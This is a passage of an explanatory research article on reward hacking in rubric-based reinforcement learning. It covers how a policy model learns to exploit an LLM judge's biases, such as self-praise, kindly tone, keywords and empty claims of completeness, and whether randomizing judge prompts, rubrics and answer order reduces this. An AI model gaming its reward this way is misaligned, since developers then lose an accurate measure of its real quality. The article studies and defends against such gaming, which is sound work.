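# Randomizing judge prompts, rubric wording and answer order when a language model grades training

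## How a model trained on a judge's scores learns the judge's quirks

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models, a model produces answers, receives a number for each (the reward), and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. For many tasks, a second language model (the judge) provides the reward by grading each answer from the model in training (the policy). Judges have quirks. For example, a judge may overrate long answers or answers that claim to be good. Because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, the policy can learn to satisfy those quirks instead of learning the skill the developer intended. One proposed safeguard is to randomly vary the judge's instruction, its list of requirements or the order in which it reads the answers, so that no fixed judge grades the policy for long. It is still unclear whether the policy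 then exploits the judge less or simply learns from a noisier reward.

### One training step

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge because a short program can compare the final number with the known answer or run the code against tests. No such program exists for grading medical advice or explanations. Developers have often used reward models instead, which are networks that learn to score answers from pairs that people have ranked. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models need many comparisons and tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. A general-purpose language model can start grading from an instruction alone, without ranked pairs.

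In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer by itself, for instance from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one, and a developer can turn the verdicts into rewards by counting how often an answer wins.

A bare request for a score leaves the judge to settle what counts. A rubric narrows that down: it is a written list of requirements, each of them a criterion, usually with a weight. Take the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why leaves turn yellow in autumn." An invented rubric for it might look like this:

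| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that the green pigment, chlorophyll, breaks down | 5 |
| Explains that the yellow pigment was in the leaf all along | 3 |
| Mentions that shorter days set off the change | 1 |
| Uses words a ten-year-old knows | 1 |

The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). With *w* for the weights and *c* for the marks, the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met:

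r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

An answer that meets every criterion except the one about shorter days scores (5 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.9. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model use a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. Policies trained on that overall score did best. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, they scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than policies trained on ratings given without a rubric.

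Their training step starts with a prompt, to which the policy, a model of 7 billion parameters, samples 16 answers. These 16 form the rollout group. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, supplies a reward for each. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

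Training makes every token of the answer (roughly, every word or piece of a word) more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the policy samples four answers about the leaves. Answer D ends with the claim that it has covered the whole process, and the judge wrongly gives it credit for the chlorophyll criterion. The last two columns of the table below show the effect of this mistake.

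| Answer | Criteria really met | Reward | Advantage | Reward with the mistake | Advantage with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chlorophyll, yellow pigment, plain words | 0.9 | +1.57 | 0.9 | +1.43 |
| B | Chlorophyll | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.5 | −0.65 |
| C | Yellow pigment, plain words | 0.4 | −0.39 | 0.4 | −1.17 |
| D | Shorter days, plain words | 0.2 | −1.18 | 0.7 | +0.39 |

One wrong mark turns D from the most discouraged answer of the group into one that the update reinforces, empty assurance included. B suffers as well, although its own score has not moved, because the group mean has risen above it. (The exact figures depend on how one computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four in the variance would shrink every advantage here by about 13%.)

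### A mistake that repeats

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias that depends on features of the answer, and random noise. Noise pushes the policy in different directions at different steps, so later steps mostly undo the damage from a single random error. But a fixed judge's bias pushes in the same direction every time the feature that triggers it appears. Each update makes that feature a little more common, so it appears more often in the next rollout groups and collects more reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues use this sum to define reward hacking as continued growth in the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stays level or falls.

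Training logs don't show true quality, so researchers compare the training judge's marks with those of a reference judge, a stronger model outside the training loop. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of reference judges from different model families. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the overclaim, which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the reference judge rejects. The training judge's mistaken credit gives Answer D an overclaim of one criterion in four.

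The problem is older than language-model judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies against learned reward models and used a fixed "gold" model in place of human raters. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point.

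A flaw in the judge does no harm until the policy produces an answer that exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy (1.5 billion parameters) on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only reward, and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a bare claim of correctness without any working. For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation set in, the kind with the highest product was the first to be exploited. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first kind correctly in only 6 of them. Exploitation set in only after the judge had rewarded between 234 and 804 answers of that kind.

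The policy exploited the judge only on hard prompts. On these prompts, a worthless answer that fools the judge is often the only success in its rollout group, and GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt. The untrained policy almost never produced worthless answers of this kind (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on them. All of these results are therefore good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits when several are available, but weak evidence about how often it would find one unaided.

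Some of a judge's mistakes also have little effect beyond the questions it misgraded. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised that answer for that question, and almost nothing carried over to new questions. Doubt about a whole kind of question did carry over. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. On former-state questions outside the training set, the policy then refused to name 98% of the capitals it had previously known. When the words "I don't know" were blocked, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

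The form of an answer also carried over. When the grader gave higher scores to long answers, the policy wrote long answers to new questions in 8 of 8 runs. A policy can learn from its judge whatever it can recognise in the prompt or in the form of its own answer, such as length, tone or self-praise.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, the judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows when the policy began to use any of them. Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL, to avoid this problem. One judge scores the answer against its rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a single chosen feature. The policy trains on the sum, but the researchers log the two parts separately so they can see when they diverge.

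The experiments used four planted biases. The lexical bias gives a bonus for particular words, the format bias for a particular layout, the tone bias for blessings and other kind phrases, and the self-praise bias for answers that praise themselves. Each bias was used in one run on HealthBench and one on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with explicit constraints, with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B as the policy. In six of the eight runs, the policy exploited the bonus. The training reward kept rising in those runs while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

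To find when hacking began, Wang and colleagues looked for the step at which the two scores clearly differed and a sizeable share of the top-scoring answers showed the planted feature.

| Planted bias | Onset on HealthBench (training step) | Onset on VerInstruct (training step) |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 68 | No hacking |
| Lexical | 91 | 116 |
| Format | No hacking | 301 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 478 |

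The policy took about seven times as long to start exploiting the bonus for self-praise as the one for a kindly tone. The proposed explanation is that a policy finds a bias more easily when the feature that triggers it already tends to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps on HealthBench, kindly phrases were about as common in successful answers as in failed ones (an odds ratio of 1.02), whereas self-praise was much rarer in successful answers (0.57). Ordinary training for quality therefore discouraged self-praise, so the policy discovered that bonus late. The two runs without hacking loosely fit this explanation, since blessings are rare in instruction-following tasks and rigid layouts are rare in medical answers. Six onsets from six runs are too few to establish a general rule, though the order was the same in the runs that Wang and colleagues repeated with other bonus sizes.

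Those repeats are relevant to randomization, which might weaken a bias without removing it. On HealthBench, cutting the lexical bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed the onset of hacking from step 91 to step 133 but did not stop it. Raising the bonus to 1.0 brought the onset forward to step 70.

Once the policy began exploiting a bias, the behaviour usually spread fast. On HealthBench, the lexical trigger appeared in 20% of the top-scoring answers at step 93 and 60% at step 111. Format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, probably because the layout is hard for such a small model to produce. Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 66% of attempts when explicitly asked to use it, compared with 95% or more for the other three features.

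Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 after clean training and fell to 23.7 after training with the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising policy scored higher than the cleanly trained one, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model also rewards what the policy had learned, which is a good reason to distrust any check that uses a judge much like the one in training.

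CHERRL shows that a policy can find and amplify a consistent bias in its judge. Its step counts probably don't apply to real judges, whose biases are smaller and less clear-cut than a bonus that switches on and off. The "clean" score also comes from a language model, although it differed from scores given by two of the researchers by an average of only 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides evidence from medicine and science without planted biases, and it distinguishes two problems. Sometimes the training judge credits criteria that the reference judges reject. In other cases the judging is sound but the rubric is flawed. Judges who were given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Rewording the judge's instruction will not add a requirement that the rubric leaves out.

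Two of the eight CHERRL runs ended without hacking, as did 9 of the 21 runs in which Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with planted patterns on hard prompts. Longer training might have changed either count, but these experiments don't support a claim as strong as the one Li, Song and colleagues (2026) make in *CARE*, that hacking of an unchanging rubric is inevitable. Their remedy is to rewrite the rubric during training whenever a comparison with a trusted answer exposes an exploit.

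Randomization requires less of developers because they don't have to work out which exploit the policy has found. In pairwise judging, they can swap the order of the two answers. They can also vary the instruction's wording, the rating scale and the order of the criteria from one call to the next, or score each answer on a random subset of the criteria.

Randomizing the judge prompt, rubric wording or answer order can only reduce errors that depend on what is varied. A judge that overrates self-praise under one instruction may overrate it under every instruction. Similarly, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that combining different judges reduces the biases peculiar to one judge but leaves those they share. For each kind of variation, the question is therefore whether the policy ends up exploiting the judge less, or still exploits it while getting a less steady reward.

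## What random variation does to the reward and the training update

Suppose a developer writes five instructions for one judge, each meant to ask for the same judgment in different words. An answer will rarely get exactly the same score under all five of these wording variants. Its score under any one of them has four parts:

score = true quality + shared error + wording-specific error + sampling noise

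Shared error is the part of the judge's mistake that appears under all five variants, such as extra credit for self-praise. Wording-specific error appears under only some variants. Sampling noise is the difference in scores when the same judge reads the same instruction and answer twice, which occurs because language models usually choose their output partly at random. The formula splits the bias term in Wang and colleagues' model into shared and wording-specific error. It resembles the formula for panels of different judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026).

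*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an error that probably depended on the wording of the judge's instruction. An automatic optimiser was rewriting a language model's prompt, and a judge was scoring the reasons the model gave for its decisions. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the model open every explanation with a rigid preamble full of them. The preamble raised the score but added nothing of substance. The paper calls this overfitting to the judge's phrasing. If the preference for those keywords did come from the instruction's vocabulary, a judge given a differently worded instruction would have rewarded the preamble less.

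Sampling noise can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from repeating the same question. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that repeated calls under one instruction measure only this noise. To detect wording-specific error, researchers have to vary the wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this and treats each prompt variant as a separately distorted measurement of one underlying quality. Any error that all the variants share would end up in that estimate of quality.

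### One variant at random, or the average of all five

The developer can pick one of the five variants at random for each prompt, or run all five and average the scores. Both give the same reward on average, but with 16 answers in a rollout group, picking one takes 16 judge calls and running all five takes 80.

Suppose a confident opening sentence raises an answer's reward by 0.4 under the third of five instruction variants and by nothing under the other four. A real improvement, such as adding a missing step to an explanation, raises it by 0.1 under all five. If the judge used only the third variant, the exploit would add four times as much reward as the improvement. Across all five variants, the exploit adds an average of 0.4 / 5 = 0.08, slightly less than the improvement's 0.1.

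The margin is small, and if two of the five variants had the same weakness, the exploit would earn 0.16 on average and come out ahead again. If all five had it, the exploit would earn 0.4, the same as with a single fixed instruction. An answer that uses the confident opening and also supplies the missing step earns 0.18, so even an exploit worth 0.08 is worth including if adding it doesn't lower the reward in other ways.

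Drawing and averaging differ in how steady the reward is. Under a random draw, the exploit receives 0.4 one time in five and nothing otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.16, twice the average reward. Averaging all five scores removes this variation and cuts the variance of the sampling noise to a fifth.

Neither method takes away the fixed target. If the five variants stay the same throughout training, so does their average, and over many steps that average is what the policy learns to satisfy. (*Rubric Dropout* similarly describes its own objective as an average over all the smaller rubrics that the random draw can produce.) The hope is that the average contains less error than a typical single instruction. When the wording-specific errors of *J* variants are independent of each other and of the shared error, the formula that Afrin and Shihab derive for judge panels gives:

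variance of the average error = variance of the shared error + (variance of the wording-specific error) / J

Averaging over more variants shrinks only the error that differs between them. Judges' errors overlap, so averaging helps less than it would if the judges were independent. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of a panel of four evaluator models and found that the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging them therefore reduced the error variance by about a third, whereas four independent judges would have reduced it by three quarters. Errors probably overlap even more when a single model is given five wordings, although results from a panel of four models can't confirm this.

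Training runs with several judges show the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was an average over four evaluator models, one of them the policy itself, and it was visibly smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the averaged reward kept rising.

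Afrin and Shihab also relate the leftover error to how hard a system searches for high scores. Suppose a system generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, and *v* describes the spread of the error left after averaging. That answer's expected score exceeds its quality by at most √(2v ln K), apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt. Halving *v* while raising *K* from 8 to 64 leaves this limit unchanged. The result covers selection from a fixed number of answers and doesn't automatically extend to a policy that keeps changing during training. Still, it is a reason to expect that reducing the error will more reliably delay the selection of answers with inflated scores than prevent it.

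Variants that agree may still share an error. If all five give an answer 0.9, the answer may be worth 0.9, or it may be worth 0.5 with a shared error of 0.4. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. Comparing the variants with a reference judge helps, but the reference judge's random mistakes affect every comparison at once, so they look just like shared error.

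### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Equal average rewards lead to equal average updates if training only subtracts the group mean. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a closely related problem in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They train models to recommend films to Reddit users, and each request has replies from several people suggesting different films. The standard method picks one person's reply and rewards the policy for naming films in it, much as a developer might pick one judge instruction. Averaging the reward over all the replies leaves the expected update unchanged and never increases its variance, as long as the scale of the advantages is fixed.

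GRPO's scale is not fixed, because it divides by the standard deviation of each rollout group. Take a group of eight answers in which seven have the same score and one has a higher score. The higher answer gets an advantage of +2.47 and the rest get −0.35, whether the lead is 0.4 or 0.004. (These figures follow Li and colleagues in dividing by one less than the group size when computing the variance.)

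Suppose the higher-scoring answer is the one with the confident opening, and the other seven are equally good answers without it. If the developer draws variants at random, the third variant comes up one time in five, and the exploit then gets the full +2.47. Under any other variant all eight answers tie, and the group produces no update. Training therefore reinforces the exploit a fifth as often as it would with the third variant alone, but at full strength each time, and never penalizes it. If the developer averages the five scores first, the exploit leads by only 0.08 in every such group, but the division still raises this to +2.47 every time, which cancels the whole benefit of having five variants.

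Groups usually also contain some real differences, which change the result. In the next table, one answer has the exploit, another has the real improvement, and six have neither.

| How the group is scored | Exploit | Real improvement | Each plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third variant drawn (1 time in 5) | +2.40 | +0.27 | −0.44 |
| Another variant drawn (4 times in 5) | −0.35 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
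| Average advantage over many draws | +0.20 | +2.03 | −0.37 |
| All five scores averaged first | +1.37 | +1.85 | −0.54 |

Random draws now favour the improvement over the exploit by a wide margin, while averaging the scores puts the improvement only a little ahead. Under the four sound variants, the answer with the exploit has an advantage of −0.35, the same as the plain answers, because it lacks the improvement. These variants don't penalize the exploit itself, so an answer with both would have lost nothing. They do make an exploit less likely when it displaces something they reward, for instance by using up a limited number of words.

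A developer who can run all five judge calls can instead compute the advantages separately under each variant and average them. That gives the third row of the table at every step, without the randomness of drawing one variant. Li and colleagues tested the equivalent change in their film recommender. Recall, the share of the films people suggested that appear in the model's list of 20, was 0.93 percentage points higher than when picking one reply at random.

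The division matters even more if the sound variants penalise the exploit. Without it, the penalties have to outweigh the gain, and four deductions of 0.1 would only cancel the 0.4. The division makes the size of a deduction irrelevant in a group that otherwise ties. If each of the four sound variants deducts only 0.01, then under random draws the exploit gets −2.47 four times in five and +2.47 once. The average is −1.48, so training discourages the exploit. If the developer averages the scores first, the exploit still leads by (0.4 − 0.04) / 5 = 0.072 and gets +2.47, so training encourages it.

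Drawing a variant at random and then dividing by the standard deviation thus works roughly like a vote in which every variant counts equally, however large a reward difference it produces. It works exactly like one for groups of two answers, where the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026).

Much of this arithmetic fails when the scores are noisy. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the gap that GRPO uses as the true gap between an answer and its group, plus the error in that answer's score, minus the average error in the group. When the true gaps are tiny, dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the errors as well as the gaps. A consistent deduction of 0.01 would then be lost among random differences many times its size, and each variant's vote would be nearly random.

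The film experiments give some idea of how much random draws affect training. With a policy of 2 billion parameters, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of comparisons every list scored the same, so the policy learned nothing from them; counting all the replies would have reduced that share to 12%. Averaging the reward raised recall from 21.1% to 22.5% after 2,000 steps, even with GRPO's division, so amplifying small differences did not ruin training there. It may have ruined an earlier run with a different model, which was trained on averaged rewards without a control on list length and diverged after about 850 steps.

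Li and colleagues' preferred method gives credit for a film if anyone suggested it. At 2,000 steps it led the random-reply method by about 1.5 points at each of three model sizes. When training continued until neither method improved, the lead shrank to 0.14 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.08 at 9 billion, but stayed at 0.83 at 4 billion. Much of the early lead therefore came from random draws slowing learning. Every reply was a legitimate opinion, so the policy had no faulty judge to exploit, and these experiments can't show whether random draws protect against exploitation.

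Some developers leave out the division, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. The weight is 1/√(p(1−p)), where *p* is the policy's success rate, so a prompt with a 5% success rate counts 2.3 times as much as one with a 50% rate. Without the division, drawing and averaging again produce the same expected update, and an exploit worth 0.08 on average counts for less than an improvement worth 0.1. Hard prompts, where Lyu, Zhao and Qin found exploitation, also lose their extra weight.

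### One variant for the whole group

So far, every answer in a group has been graded with the same variant. This shared draw matters because some variants make a judge harsher than others. For example, a strict variant might lower every score by 0.2 and a lenient one might raise every score by 0.2. If the developer draws separately for each answer, a weak answer can beat a strong one because it was graded with the lenient variant.

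| Answer | True quality | Advantage with a shared draw | Variant in a separate draw | Score | Advantage with separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.7 | +1.16 | Strict | 0.5 | −0.24 |
| X | 0.6 | +0.39 | Lenient | 0.8 | +1.20 |
| Y | 0.5 | −0.39 | Strict | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| Z | 0.4 | −1.16 | Lenient | 0.6 | +0.24 |

In this draw, training discourages the best answer and reinforces the worst. Any two of these answers swap rank whenever the better one gets the strict variant and the other gets the lenient one, which happens a quarter of the time. If all four answers share one draw, their scores and the group mean move up or down by the same 0.2, so the advantages don't change.

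GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also cancels differences in how widely the variants spread their scores. If one instruction leads the judge to score between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0 and 1, but the answers keep the same relative positions, the advantages are the same. Using one variant for the whole group cannot cancel an error that depends on the answer. If that variant overrates confident openings, every answer in the group with a confident opening benefits.

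Answers in the same group can share a variant without the whole training step sharing it. *Rubric Dropout*, which leaves out a random part of the rubric, chooses that part using the prompt's identifier and the step number, so all answers to one prompt are graded on the same criteria while other prompts in the step get their own draws. In a step with 50 prompts and five equally likely variants, about ten prompts would get the vulnerable one, and any single draw would have only a modest effect on the update.

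The paper's Proposition 1 deals with a small practical question that arises when criteria go missing. After leaving some out, should the developer divide by the weight of the criteria that remain, by the full weight, or by nothing? Write *c*ᵢ for the total weight of the remaining criteria that answer *i* meets, and *Z* for whichever divisor the developer chooses. Since *Z* is the same for the whole group, it cancels:

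Aᵢ = (cᵢ/Z − mean of c/Z) / (standard deviation of c/Z) = (cᵢ − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)

The only exception is a group in which all the answers tie, where the standard deviation is zero. In the rubric about autumn leaves, dropping the chlorophyll criterion leaves answers A to D with 4, 0, 4 and 2 points. The advantages are +0.78, −1.31, +0.78 and −0.26 whether these points are divided by 5, by 10 or not at all. Answers A and C now tie, although only A explained what happens to the chlorophyll, so the policy gets no credit for that explanation in this step.

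Observation 1 in the same paper offers a possible reason why leaving out criteria might hinder exploitation. Suppose that each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, and let *δ*ₖᵢ be the judge's mark for answer *i* on that criterion minus the group's average mark. Before the division by the standard deviation, the advantage of answer *i* is the sum of *w*ₖ*δ*ₖᵢ over the criteria that remain. Its mean and variance over random draws are:

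mean = (1 − f) × (advantage under the full rubric)

variance = f(1 − f) × (sum over all criteria of wₖ²δₖᵢ²)

The mean shrinks by the same factor for every answer, so dropping criteria doesn't favour honest answers on average, but the variance differs between answers. For example, two answers might each lead their group's average by 3 points under the full rubric, the first because it meets one criterion with weight 6 and the second because it meets six criteria with weight 1, where half the group meets each criterion. With *f* = 0.5, both have an average lead of 1.5. The first answer's lead is 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 0.61.

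Noisy updates slow learning, so the policy should make slower progress on a trick that satisfies one heavy criterion than on improvements that help with many. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al.) calls this motivating intuition, not an established mechanism. The paper notes that Observation 1 describes the advantage before GRPO's division, which itself depends on the remaining criteria, and that the method drops a fixed fraction of criteria instead of drawing each one independently. Another weakness of the argument is that the variance is just as high for an honest answer that leads because of one important criterion, such as the chlorophyll criterion with a weight of 5. The paper's experiments found fewer overclaims when criteria were dropped, but they don't show that this variance was responsible.

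### Rules stricter than the average

Averaging the scores always leaves an exploit some of its reward, but if the developer runs every variant on every answer, other rules can remove all of it. The minimum rule uses the lowest of the five scores. A majority rule credits a criterion only if most of the variants mark it as met, and the median works similarly for numerical scores. An agreement threshold requires some other number of variants to mark the criterion as met, up to all five. The next table applies three rules to the earlier example and some variations on it.

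| Reward under the five variants | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that works under one: 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit that works under three: 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Exploit that works under all: 0.4 five times | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Improvement that all reward: 0.1 five times | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Improvement that one misses: 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0 |

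The mean gives 0.08 both to the exploit that works under one variant and to the improvement that goes undetected under one variant. The median rewards only the improvement. But once the exploit works under three variants, the median gives it the full reward, which is worse than the mean. The minimum gives no reward to any exploit that fails under at least one variant, but it also gives none to an improvement that goes undetected under even one. None of the rules reduces the reward for an exploit that works under all five.

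These properties were known from reward models before anyone applied them to judge instructions. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that a policy can still exploit one faulty member of an averaged ensemble, whereas taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward. It also considers subtracting a multiple of the variance between members from their mean. For the exploit that works under one variant, that variance is 0.0256, so the multiple would have to exceed 3.1 before the exploit stopped increasing the reward. The minimum remains popular in theoretical work. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the worst-case reward over several models.

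Differences in harshness between variants cancel under a shared draw, but they distort the minimum. If four variants give an answer 0.6 and a strict one gives it 0.3, the minimum is the strict variant's score, and the policy is again training against one fixed instruction. An exploit that adds 0.4 under that instruction alone raises the strict score to 0.7 and the minimum from 0.3 to 0.6. To prevent this, the developer would first have to put the variants on a common scale, as Afrin and Shihab do with their judges.

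If a criterion counts as met only when every variant accepts it, the amount of deserved credit lost depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose each of five variants independently rejects a criterion that the answer meets 10% of the time. All five will then accept it only 59% of the time, while a majority will accept it 99% of the time. Real judges may mostly make the opposite mistake, accepting criteria that the answer doesn't meet. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists under a single instruction. It accepted 10.4% of the points missing from the answers but rejected only 0.1% of those present. With error rates like these, requiring five acceptances would remove about 0.5% of the credit for points that were present.

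How many false acceptances this would remove depends on how much the errors overlap between wordings. All five variants would accept a missing point about once in 80,000 cases if their errors were independent, but 10.4% of the time if every wording produced the same errors. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes, which suggests that some errors repeat. A different instruction would not necessarily help with a checklist line that the judge keeps misreading.

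Asking the same question several times also makes it possible to require that the judge's answers agree. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), ZeroGUI, a system that trains models to operate computer interfaces, queries its judge about the same screenshots several times and requires a unanimous verdict. The survey reports a drastic fall in false positives. Repetition reduces errors from sampling noise, but it would not remove a bias that the judge shows on every call.

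All these rules need every variant's score for every answer, so a developer can't reduce the number of judge calls by drawing one variant at a time. Stricter rules also produce more ties at zero, and when all the answers in a rollout group tie, the policy learns nothing from that group.

Afrin and Shihab compared the mean with the minimum and four other rules for combining scores from five evaluator models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and each rule chose one answer per problem. The minimum picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and the mean for 10.0%, a difference well within the margin of error, and none of the other rules clearly beat the mean. Using all five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The experiment tested only selection, not training, and the small model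 solved just 3% of the problems per attempt, so a real difference between the rules could easily have gone unnoticed.

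## Answer order: position bias and judging in both orders

A judge comparing two answers may choose differently if they swap places in the prompt, which is called position bias. A pair of answers has only two orders, so a developer can run both with two judge calls, whereas an instruction has too many possible wordings to try them all.

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports that two early systems, MT-Bench and PandaLM, ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts disagreed. Later papers usually cite MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, for the idea of a language-model judge.

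### Counting verdicts that fail to reverse

A judge that picks the first answer should pick the second when the answers swap places. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict doesn't reverse this way. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistency rates on 1,120 pairs of 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. These rates include pairs on which the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

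Some of this may be sampling noise. Suppose position has no effect, and on every call the judge picks answer A with probability *a*, answer B with probability *b* and a tie with probability *t*. Two independent calls then agree with probability

a² + b² + t²

which is never below one third. Noise alone can therefore make at most two thirds of the verdicts inconsistent, so the 76.2% must include a real effect of position. The other two rates could in principle be pure noise. That is unlikely, because Feng and colleagues found that their consistency scores hardly changed with the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

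Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality. Inconsistency rose sharply for every judge:

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy version | Inconsistent pairs, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
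| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The answers in a rollout group also come from a single model, so the hard version is the better guide to training. The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of nearly a quarter for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but that figure fits only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between them. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may be more consistent.

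### Judges lean in different directions

An inconsistency rate leaves open which position benefits. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three judges compare machine-written summaries of news articles in both orders, at temperature zero to keep sampling noise low. They then set aside ties and the pairs on which a judge chose the same summary both times. They call the remaining pairs "biased samples" and sort them as follows:

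| Judge | Biased samples | Chose the first summary both times | Chose the second summary both times | Other inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The summary shown second therefore won both times in 47.9% of the biased samples for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 83.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 87.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The main experiments used 1,000 pairs. If the biased samples come from those same pairs, the summary shown second won both times in about 7%, 27% and 79% of all pairs, respectively.

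Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that gives each judge a single number for its position bias. For two equally good summaries, and leaving out ties, the model implies that the later summary wins 55% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 76% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash figure is too close to 50% to count as a clear bias.

The paper suggests that combining judges with opposing biases cancels those biases out. But these three all favour the later summary, so combining them would only dilute the strongest bias. A judge of 7 billion parameters that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,500 examples leaned the other way, favouring the first answer in 19.8% of comparisons and the second in 6.7%. GPT-4, which had supplied the training verdicts, favoured the first in 6.1% and the second in 8.1%. A developer therefore has to measure each judge's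 bias separately.

### What averaging cancels

Let *d* be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B apart from any effect of order, and let *b* be a constant bonus for whichever answer comes first. (If the judge leans towards the later answer, *b* is negative.) Then:

preference for A when A comes first = d + b

preference for A when A comes second = d − b
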